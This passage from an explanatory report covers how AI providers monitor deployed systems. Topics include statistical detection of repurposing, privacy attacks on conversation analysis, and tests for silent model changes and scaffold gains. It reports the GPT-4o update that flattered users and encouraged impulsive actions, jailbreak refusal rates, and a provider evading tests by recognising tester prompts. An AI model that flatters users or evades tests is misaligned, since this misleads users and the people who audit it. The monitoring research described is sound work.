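| Correct flags | 180 | 900 |
| False flags | 1,998 | 1,990 |
| All flags, as a share of conversations | 1.09% | 1.45% |
| Correct flags, as a share of all flags | 8% | 31% |

Even in the second month, more than two-thirds of the flags are wrong. The classifier is reasonably accurate, but there are 199 ordinary conversations for every one that involves ranking CVs, so wrongly flagging 1% of the ordinary ones produces more flags than the real cases do. The provider could not fairly warn or suspend a customer because of a single flag.

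The total is much more reliable. A standard test compares the change in the flag rate with the change that chance alone would typically produce:

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two flag rates, *p* is their average and *n* is the number of conversations each month. The rate rose by 0.356 percentage points and the denominator is about 0.035 percentage points, so *z* is about 10. By chance alone, *z* would be above 2 or below −2 only about one time in twenty, and would practically never reach 10.

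Suppose a single employer runs the same test on its own 2,000 conversations a month. It would expect about 22 flags in the first month and 29 in the second, so *z* would be about 1, which could easily occur by chance. Because *z* grows with the square root of *n*, the employer would need about 8,000 conversations a month for *z* to reach 2. But it does not need the test, because someone could read the 29 flagged conversations in an afternoon and would find about nine real rankings among them.

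The provider's calculation depends on the false-positive rate staying at 1%. If it rose to 1.36%, the total would rise just as much with no extra rankings. The rate could rise if many people looking for work asked for help with their own CVs. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged conversations about CVs and job applications, perhaps because these documents contain a lot of personal information.

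Reading a random sample of 200 flags from each month would show whether the use had grown or only the error rate had changed. If the use had grown, about 17 flags from the first month and 62 from the second would be real rankings. If only the error rate had changed, the second month's sample would contain about 12. But staff would have to read customers' conversations, which the privacy methods described above are meant to avoid.

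The formula also treats every conversation as independent. One recruiter who opened a new chat for each of 800 CVs would account for the whole rise, so the provider should count accounts as well as conversations. Comparing consecutive months can also miss gradual growth, which is how Koops describes function creep. If the share had climbed from 0.1% to 0.5% in equal steps over 20 months, each monthly comparison would give a *z* of only about 0.5. The provider would notice the rise only by comparing each month with usage at the time of the original assessment.

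### What the logs leave out

All this assumes that the logs contain the conversations. A developer receives no logs from a downloaded model, and neither does the provider if the employer runs the whole assistant itself.

Contracts also exclude much of the traffic from analysis. The results published by Tamkin and colleagues and the pilot with outside researchers both excluded all business customers, so the HR department's requests would most likely be missing. Anthropic's safety checks cover some of the API traffic from customers who buy directly from it, but leave out certain trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep the customer's data. Even under such an agreement, a classifier could examine each request as it arrives and keep only a running count, if the customer agreed.

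Resale hides customers in a different way. Companies can use Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, where the cloud company deals with the customer and Anthropic may know little about who is asking or why. With an unauthorised reseller, many customers' requests arrive under a few accounts. Anthropic caught some resellers because their traffic looked suspicious, but it would have been harder to establish what the resellers' customers were using Claude for. OpenAI's new approval rule for intermediaries should at least let it identify the companies between it and its users, if those companies apply.

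Splitting a task into separate requests can hide it even from a provider that keeps every request. The recruiting agent might send each CV separately, ask for a score from one to ten for how well it matches a list of skills, and sort the scores with ordinary software. No request would then contain a ranking. A classifier might detect the pattern if it were given the requests together, but Anthropic could not reliably group API requests into sessions. An agent can also divide its requests among several companies' models, so that no company sees the whole task.

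The hardest cases to judge are those where the log is complete but the text is still ambiguous. "List the strengths and weaknesses of these five people" could come from a manager planning training or from one choosing whom to dismiss. An employee may ask for a summary of a CV and then reject the applicant because of it, without typing anything more. As Tamkin and colleagues note, Clio analyses conversations, not what people do as a result of them. Better classifiers will not help much here, because the missing information is not in the text, and the provider can get it only by asking the employer.

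The limits of usage logs also restrict how well OpenAI can enforce its rule on employment decisions. Anthropic warns that an agent that seems to act alone may have a person checking its work later, where the developer cannot see. Conversely, a person who appears in the log may approve every ranking without reading it.

### The privacy objections

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and colleagues, and the person described in a CV may not know that an AI system has processed it. Clio tries to protect these people's privacy by showing analysts only general descriptions of large groups of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this carries no formal guarantee. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result, is difficult to apply to descriptions in ordinary language. They relied instead on several imperfect protections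 and on tests showing that these worked in combination.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker can defeat several of these protections at once. They ran a local copy of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations mixed with invented medical ones. They then planted chats designed to make Clio reveal what a particular person had told the chatbot. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, they identified the illness in 39% of cases when the copy ran on Claude models, compared with 22% for an educated guess without Clio's output.

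A more cautious version of the attack made a guess only when the output appeared to name the illness. In tests where the attacker knew five symptoms, its guesses were always right on Claude models. But it guessed the illness of only 26% of targets when the system analysed 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues also found that automated privacy checks failed to catch major leaks.

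Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical. An attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing a study's collection dates or research questions, and Anthropic publishes the dates only afterwards. The planted conversations would then have to be selected in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic and pass automated and human review. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks, $1,000 in credits and the pilot's results, and asked them to identify users. The team identified none, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

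Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an opponent. Outside researchers who use the system, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance and plant conversations to match. The audit does not address this attack, because it tested what an outsider could learn from finished results. However, Annamalai and colleagues never attacked the live system, and the falling success rate suggests that a large provider's users run a small risk on average. The risk is still serious for the 2%, whose illnesses the attacker would learn with near certainty.

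The privacy risk comes mainly from letting a model write free descriptions of private conversations and then publishing them. A provider that already suspects its system is being used to rank CVs can avoid most of this risk by publishing only a monthly count of flags, as long as the groups are large. It needs the descriptions only to discover uses that nobody has thought of, and it could keep the descriptions inside the company.

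Stronger privacy can also make repurposing harder to find. After the audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster, so a new use would have to reach more people before it appeared. Its privacy rules for shared data also count it as a harm if someone can link an identifiable organisation to an activity it has not made public, which would include an employer's unreported use of a drafting assistant for recruitment. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that such general analysis never examines "any specific individual or customer's behavior". A regulator could therefore learn from this kind of analysis that CV ranking is spreading, but only the more intrusive safety checks could identify which employers to question.

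Stored logs carry a further risk because other people can demand them. Privacy and civil liberties experts whom Anthropic consulted raised the question of government access. A customer can avoid this risk with a zero-retention contract, but then nobody can examine past use.

### What practitioners say gets in the way

The US standards agency NIST has collected complaints from people who monitor AI systems. In 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the results into six kinds of monitoring, including checks on whether a system still works as intended, whether it is secure and whether it complies with the law. None of the six definitions mentions a change of purpose, so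 an organisation could set up all six and still have nobody responsible for noticing one.

One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others complained that each use needs its own measures, which makes it hard to build one monitoring tool for many customers. Organisations also lacked a plan for what to do when they found something odd.

Developers often do not know how people use their models unless the companies that build on those models tell them. Those companies may be unable to, because the logs can contain personal data that they need consent to share, or because they have promised their business customers confidentiality. Employers' logs can also be incomplete, because staff who have an approved AI tool sometimes use personal accounts instead. If the HR employees ranked CVs that way, their employer would have no record of it, and their requests would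 look to the developer like any other consumer's.

Rao and colleagues did not measure how common each obstacle is, and people who attend workshops on monitoring probably care about it more than most. Even so, participants said competitive pressure made oversight hard to sustain, and they complained about its cost and administrative burden. Better software would lower the cost but would not give a company a reason to search its logs. A provider that found 1,000 CV rankings there might have to warn paying customers or block a use they valued, and the AI Act would not require it to search as long as the assistant counted as a drafting product.

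## Whether a change in the underlying model can be detected

Usage logs look normal when only the model has changed, because staff keep asking the workplace assistant for the same kinds of letters. Someone has to examine the answers to notice the change.

### How a product changes while its name stays the same

Developers often retrain a model without renaming it. OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and gave it five major updates over the next year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved fine-tuning, or further training of a model that can already produce text.

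Many companies also run models that others developed and can alter what customers receive. A company may compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes it cheaper to run but can worsen its answers. It may also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three occasions in 2025 when the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the platform X ran with altered system prompts. xAI blamed rogue employees twice and a faulty update once, so even the company running a system may not know at first that it has changed.

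A product can also send some requests to another model. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the model that answers ChatGPT users who have used up their allowance, according to Collab365's *OpenAI swaps hidden fallback model in ChatGPT*. Users cannot select this model.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same prompts. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Zou told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse, although some news headlines said ChatGPT was getting stupider.

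Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied to the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". The paper had tested only primes, so this change in the default guess looked like a collapse in ability. The programming result had a similar flaw. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and Chen and colleagues counted the result as a failure without checking whether the code itself was correct.

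The figures above come from the revised version of Chen and colleagues' paper. When they removed the extra text, 52% of GPT-4's programs passed the tests in March and 70% did in June. GPT-4 had become better at these programming problems, but any product that ran its answers directly would have broken.

The revised prime test included 500 composite numbers, and the March version still did far better than the June one. The apparent conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's result probably comes from the choice of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range in which about 82% of composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that answered "prime" unless it spotted one of those three factors would score about 91% on the revised test but get all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites wrong. The March version's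 84% is therefore weak evidence that it could test for primes properly. The clearest change was that the June version stopped showing its reasoning, although the prompt asked it to think step by step. The average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Capabilities come mainly from the long and expensive first stage of training, which developers do not repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and can bring out or suppress a capability. In the 2023 results, Narayanan and Kapoor found changed behaviour but no evidence of lost capability.

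Whether a change in behaviour or in capability matters depends on the assessment. The workplace assistant's provider assessed letters that the model wrote under a particular system prompt, so a change in behaviour can invalidate the results even if a different prompt would restore the earlier behaviour. An assessment of whether a model could help someone build a weapon has to measure capability, which a refusal may hide. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of Chen and colleagues' sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, but 78% and 31% with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals.

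OpenAI had labelled the March and June models as separate versions, so the dispute did not concern a silent change. A later case comes closer to one. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

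### How many prompts a comparison needs

The simplest outside test is to save a set of prompts and a scoring method at the time of the assessment, and run them again later. Suppose the assistant's provider saved 100 drafting prompts, and the assessed version passed 80% of them, but some months later the product passes 70%. In the formula used above for the CV flags, the average pass rate is 0.75, so the denominator is √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or about 0.061, and *z* is about 1.6. Chance alone could easily produce a drop this large. With 1,000 prompts in each round, the same drop gives a *z* of about 5.2, which chance would almost never produce.

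With 150 prompts, *z* would reach 2, the usual threshold, if the measured fall were exactly ten points. But measured falls vary around the true one, so with that many prompts the provider would miss a true ten-point fall about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, known as a power of 80%, the provider would need about 290 prompts in each round. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% with the same power would require about 2,900.

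The provider can often do better by comparing the rounds prompt by prompt. If *b* prompts passed before and now fail, and *c* prompts failed before and now pass, then

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

Ten new failures and no new passes among 100 prompts give a *z* of 3.2. Twenty-five new failures and 15 new passes also lower the pass rate by ten points, but give a *z* of only 1.6. The second pattern is more likely when a model's answers vary a lot from run to run, so it is worth running the old version twice to measure that variation. Chen and colleagues did this with an opinion survey. GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June on 27% of questions, but they also differed between runs of the same version, on 2.8% of questions in March and 7.0% in June.

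Frequent testing produces false alarms. If a provider ran a test every hour, and results crossed the alarm threshold by chance one time in twenty, it would get about 440 false alarms a year. It would need a stricter threshold or a second test to confirm each alarm.

Pass rates can also stay the same when a model changes in ways that do not affect whether its answers are right. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that compressed models scored close to the originals on standard benchmarks. A company's scores may differ from published ones simply because it uses a different temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

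### Comparing the answers themselves

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text of the answers, so nobody has to mark them right or wrong. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from a reference model, *P*, and from the service under test, *Q*. A two-sample test then estimates how likely it is that a single source would produce two batches as different as these. Gao and colleagues measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

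MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are two answers from *P* to the same prompt, *y* and *y*′ are two from *Q*, and E means the average over many pairs. The function *k* measures how similar two answers are. The version that worked best counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word). If pairs from *P* match in 20 positions on average, pairs from *Q* also match in 20, and mixed pairs match in only 14, the MMD is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. If *P* and *Q* are the same, mixed pairs match as often as the others and the MMD is zero, apart from chance variation. The tester can estimate how large an MMD chance would produce by pooling the answers, splitting them at random into two groups many times and calculating the MMD each time.

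Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts and ten answers to each. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and watermarked models, whose word choices carry a hidden pattern that identifies the source. It was much weaker at detecting mild compression, from 32 to 16 bits. It detected almost every substitution of a different model, but only about three-quarters of substitutions between some closely related models in Meta's Llama family.

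The test can detect a change in a model even when the prompts are unrelated to what changed. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming data and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. The test still detected the change more than half the time. A provider could therefore detect a change by testing the letters a model writes, even if the developer had meant to change only its programming ability.

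In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies served four Llama models. Because Meta publishes the models, they could run the originals for comparison. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit original, and 11 of the 31 did. Each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclosed that Liang co-founded Together AI and said that no provider saw the results before publication.

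A large MMD does not mean the answers are worse. On programming problems, differences in MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. In one case, the two versions had a large MMD although both solved few problems, because one wrote faulty code and the other wrote nonsense.

*DiFR* (2025) also describes a rank-based test for outsiders who can run a copy of the original model. They draw one answer from the service and about a hundred from the copy, then check where the service's answer ranks among the copy's by probability. Over many prompts, an unchanged model should produce high, middle and low ranks equally often. Outsiders have no copy of closed models such as GPT or Claude, so they can only compare new answers with ones they saved earlier.

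### Cheaper tests on single tokens

A language model generates each token by first calculating a probability for every possible next token. Some services report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Nearly any retraining or compression shifts these log probabilities slightly, even when the text of the answers stays the same. To detect such shifts, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the log probabilities. They averaged each token's log probability over several requests made before a possible change and several made after it, then took the mean difference between the two sets of averages.

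The study compared three methods on 290 deliberately altered models, with changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. The score in the table is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| MMD on longer answers | 0.67 | $146 |
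| Probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The token method was cheap enough to run hourly on 189 commercial endpoints for over four months. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no independent record of real changes, so they used a strict threshold. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

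In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, provided probabilities. They therefore developed a method that needs only the text. They look for short prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the answer. At the lowest temperature, a model normally picks the most likely token every time, so small changes to the model rarely show. When two tokens are nearly tied, however, a tiny change can make the model pick one of them every time.

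The tester sends each tied prompt 50 times, and later sends it three more times. If both tokens were equally likely, an unchanged model would give the same token all three times in a quarter of cases, but it would do so on all of five such prompts only about one time in a thousand. Over 23 days the method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one with about twice as many parameters.

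A change that affects only some requests is harder to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the number of queries needed as

*m* = ln(1/δ) / (ε*q*)

where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, *q* is the chance that an answer from the substitute gives it away, and δ is the chance of missing it that the tester will accept. If one request in ten goes to the substitute, *q* is 0.37 and δ is 5%, the tester needs about 80 queries. If only 0.8% of requests do, the tester needs about 1,000.

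A dishonest company could recognise a tester's prompts and answer them with the old model. A prompt consisting only of "x" would be easy to spot. Prompts that resemble ordinary requests are harder to recognise, but they cost more. Companies can also obstruct cheap tests without meaning to. For example, in September 2025 OpenAI began requiring answers of at least 16 tokens from some models when customers reached them through OpenRouter.

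In the workplace example, the provider could run most of these tests on the model it buys. The employer usually sees only finished letters, so it would have to rerun saved prompts and compare the answers.

### What the companies' own tests missed

Developers do not always know how their changes to a model have affected its behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

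Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's test sets, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the favourable results. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the trial measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

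Early usage and user feedback made the problem clear within two days of the full release. *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (VentureBeat, 2025) described widespread reports of the model supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI edited the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It had expected the update to be subtle and had not proactively announced it.

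Anthropic's faults that summer did not involve a new model at all. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the worse answers to three errors in the systems that run Claude:

- From 5 August, some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. The share was about 0.8% at first and peaked at 16% on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers.
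- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code.
- A software update on the same day exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips. As a result, the system sometimes discarded the likeliest next token.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Pass rates also change little when a problem affects only a small share of requests. If 0.8% of requests were affected and all of them failed, a pass rate of 80% would fall only to about 79.4%, because a fifth of those requests would have failed anyway. A test would need about 62,000 prompts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. A tester on Amazon's cloud could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong, because the routing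 error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there.

User complaints led Anthropic to the faults only slowly, because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the traffic. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use.

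Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026, this time with the product around the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's programming agent in March and April. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt limited the length of its answers. The company had tested that line for several weeks without seeing a decline. When it later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. The API was unaffected, so testing the model there would not have revealed the problem. Feedback and reproducible examples from users again played a large part in finding the faults.

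In both of Anthropic's cases, a record of the model version would have shown no change. The workplace assistant's provider should therefore test the finished product as well as the model it buys, using the same cloud service and settings as its customers.

### What a test can establish

The tests on text and tokens can show, with a known rate of false alarms, that a service's outputs differ from a saved baseline, but not why they differ. Chauvin and colleagues found one endpoint where the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software split up text. An alert of this kind is a good reason to run more expensive tests, but not to withdraw a product.

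To find out which capability has changed, testers need tasks that measure it and more than one way of wording the prompt. Chen and colleagues had to separate GPT-4's code from its formatting to see that its programming had improved. If a model fails under the old prompt but succeeds under a new one, its behaviour has changed but not its capability. The provider may then be able to fix the product by rewriting the system prompt, though it would have to test the result.

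To decide whether the old assessment still holds, the provider has to repeat the parts that the change could affect and compare the results with limits set in advance. Matching results do not rule out a fall in performance. If the assistant passes on 80% of 100 prompts in both rounds, a true fall of as much as 11 points is still plausible. With 1,000 prompts, the figure is about 3.5 points. The provider should decide how large a fall would matter before choosing the number of prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that none of the earlier studies of behavioural drift it reviews reports the resolution of its measurements, meaning the smallest change they could detect.

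Repeating the original assessment after a model update tests only the use that assessment covered. The assistant could pass every drafting test and still have become much worse at ranking CVs, or more biased. Nobody would have a baseline for CV ranking, because the original assessment included no CVs.

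## How far tools and connections change what a system can do

A system's abilities depend on the software around the model as well as on the model. When the IT department connected the workplace assistant to the applicant database, the assistant became able to do things its assessors had never seen it do. The tests described above would not detect this change, because they compare the model's answers with saved ones, and the model had not changed.

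### How the same model gains ability

Search lets a model read facts that it would otherwise have to recall from training. Code execution lets it calculate exactly and check its work by writing a program, running it, reading any error message and trying again. Memory lets it keep notes between sessions, or replace the record of the early part of a long job with a summary once the full text no longer fits in its input.

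Repeated attempts raise the chance of getting a correct answer even if the model itself doesn't improve. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A user benefits only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer, such as a test program or an expert.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it prompts, memory, tools and repeated attempts. According to *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a model that can do every step of a procedure may still be unable to do the whole procedure in one go. The scaffold calls the model repeatedly, stores the intermediate results and uses them to choose the next call. The paper's experiments include models trained from scratch on nested brackets and on Sokoban, a maze-like puzzle.

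The power to act is different, because a tool that sends an email or edits a record need not make any answer better.

### Skill and reach

Skill here means how well a system does a task, and reach means what it can change in the world. Stein's categories of agent tools roughly match this distinction. Perception tools read data and reasoning tools analyse it, so they mainly add skill. Action tools, which make up a growing share of tool use, change something outside the agent, so they add reach. Code execution often adds both, because a program can check a sum or delete a folder.

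Giving a system new tools can cause harm even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose an assistant drafts letters to customers, and 20 of every 1,000 contain a serious mistake. Employees who read the drafts catch 18 of those, so two bad letters go out. If the assistant gains an email tool and nobody reads the letters first, all 20 go out. The error rate in the assessment is still correct, but ten times as many mistakes reach customers.

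An auditor can learn much of what a system can access by reading its permissions, but has to test the system to learn how skilled it is. General-purpose tools make it harder to tell from the permissions what the system can access. As Stein points out, a chatbot without a Google Drive tool can still get into a user's Drive if it has a browser and the login details, or if it can run code and has an access token. So an auditor has to list the system's credentials as well as its tools.

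Schnurr describes how wider reach can also affect a system's purpose. A general-purpose assistant that has tools, can plan, and is connected to systems across a company might start contributing to recruitment, although nobody deployed it for that.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Search, prompting and repeated attempts improve scores on different tests, which makes them hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They asked how much more computation a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. If *C* is the computation that went into training the model, and *C*′ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the addition, then

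compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

The model Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, compared with 3.1 × 10²³ for the much larger GPT-3. Toolformer still beat GPT-3 on facts, arithmetic and dates, so on those tests the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. They gave no significant gain on translation, although one of them was a translator.

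Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other additions:

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | About 13 on answering questions | Unchanged |
| Looking up similar text in a database | About 43 on one set of texts, almost none on two others | Up to 10% higher |
| Examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | About 9 on some tests, less on others | Up to 10 times higher |
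| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on mathematical word problems | About 200 times higher |
| An agent that explores many possible actions | More than 10 on programming | About 80 times higher |

Teaching a model to use an addition typically cost less than 1% of what its original training cost. Far more people can therefore extend a powerful model than train one.

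The individual figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from papers that may have used flattering tests. Some comparisons also mix the effect of the addition with other differences between models. The unit is meaningless for tasks that a bare model cannot do at all, which include much of what agents do. It also does not measure reach. An email tool would have a gain of about 1 on any test of letter writing, even though it lets the system send what it writes.

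Davidson and colleagues concluded that testers looking for dangerous capabilities should use the best additions available and treat the result as a minimum, because someone may later find better additions. They suggested that developers keep a safety buffer by starting protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. The buffer could be smaller if the developer monitored how customers extend its model.

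### Comparisons that keep the model fixed

Later studies have varied the tools or the scaffold directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, excerpted on the web page *Humanity’s Last Exam*, describes a test of very hard academic questions with and without tools. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving one model's prompts and tools for cybersecurity tasks (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025).

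Three other papers compare scaffolds. *AgencyBench* (2026) moved models from a general scaffold to scaffolds supplied by Anthropic and OpenAI. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analysed public entries on the programming test SWE-bench. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed one setting on simulated customer-service tasks.

| Source | Model | Tasks | What varied | Result |
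|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 2,500 academic questions | Search, code execution and longer working sessions | 56.8% without, 64.7% with |
| Starace | Claude Opus 4.7 | 86 harder questions, three attempts each | Scaffold and some tools | 56% at worst, 84% at best |
| Starace | GPT-5.5 | The same 86 questions | Scaffold and some tools | About 76% at worst, 82% at best |
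| AISI | A leading model | Cybersecurity development set | Prompts, tools and scaffold | Up by nearly 10 points |
| *AgencyBench* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 scenarios | Anthropic's own scaffold | Up by 20.5% |
| *Coding Agents Have Converged* | Models entered with at least two scaffolds | 500 programming tasks | Scaffold | Median gap of 15.6 points |
| *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* | GPT-4o | 15 retail tasks | One scaffold setting | Gap of 27 points |

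The largest gaps are also among the least certain. On 15 tasks, a 27-point gap is a difference of four tasks, and chance variation in a single run was about two tasks. Starace's figure for Opus 4.7 excludes runs that a software fault spoiled. Counting them as failures shrinks the gap from 28 points to 14. The fault occurred when Claude fetched web pages, so excluding those runs may also have removed some harder attempts. The simplest scaffold had a full web browser, while the others had a search tool and a text editor, so the result for Opus combines the effects of scaffold and tools.

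The SWE-bench figure is based on many more tasks, but developers chose which scaffolds to enter. Repeat entries that named the same scaffold and model differed by a median of 5.4 points. One such combination was entered three times and solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, presumably because its developers had changed the scaffold between entries. A scaffold's name, like a model's name, is therefore not enough to identify what an assessor tested.

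Search can also raise a model's score without adding skill if the model finds the answers online. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the academic questions, and a second model checked every transcript for copied answers.

### More attempts and larger budgets

A customer can also change what a system does by letting it work for longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to 30 million tokens per attempt at a task, at least ten times the usual limit, and let them submit up to 999 answers. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this and related work, reports that raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25% on 186 software tasks. Performance on 100 academic questions improved by about 22% with up to five million tokens, although the models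 had no search or code tools for those questions.

In half of McFadyen and colleagues' runs, the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right. Programmers often have a similar check, because they can run tests on their code. An HR department has no such check for a ranking, so it should expect less from repeated attempts.

A larger token budget can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. AISI measured the length of cybersecurity tasks by the time they take a skilled human, and estimated the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. An assessment that used the smaller budget would not cover a customer who chose the larger one, even if the tools were the same. Better scaffolds can also reduce the number of tokens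 needed. The scaffold that AISI improved needed only about 13% of the tokens to reach the same 25% success rate.

These results support Davidson and colleagues' general claim that cheap additions can matter as much as expensive training. On a subset of the SWE-bench entries, the estimated effects of scaffolds spanned 38 points and those of models spanned 48. But the later studies give little support for assigning a fixed gain to each technique. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 gained at least as much from scaffolds as Anthropic's smaller models did once the spoiled runs were left out, although Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so an estimate from a 2023 model could be too low for its successors.

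Extra computation cannot always replace training. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models without special training in reasoning leveled off below models that had it, even when given ten times as much computation per answer.

### Where additions made little difference

Changing the scaffold raised GPT-5.5's score by at most six points on Starace's harder questions and about four on the easier ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in the study, answered 23% of the easier questions correctly when it had to write a full plan first, about 23 points below its score with its best scaffold.

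More tool calls did not mean better results. On the harder questions, the simplest scaffold averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, while the two structured ones averaged about nine and six. Yet the simplest scaffold was not the most accurate for any of the five models. The number of calls in a provider's logs is therefore a poor measure of skill.

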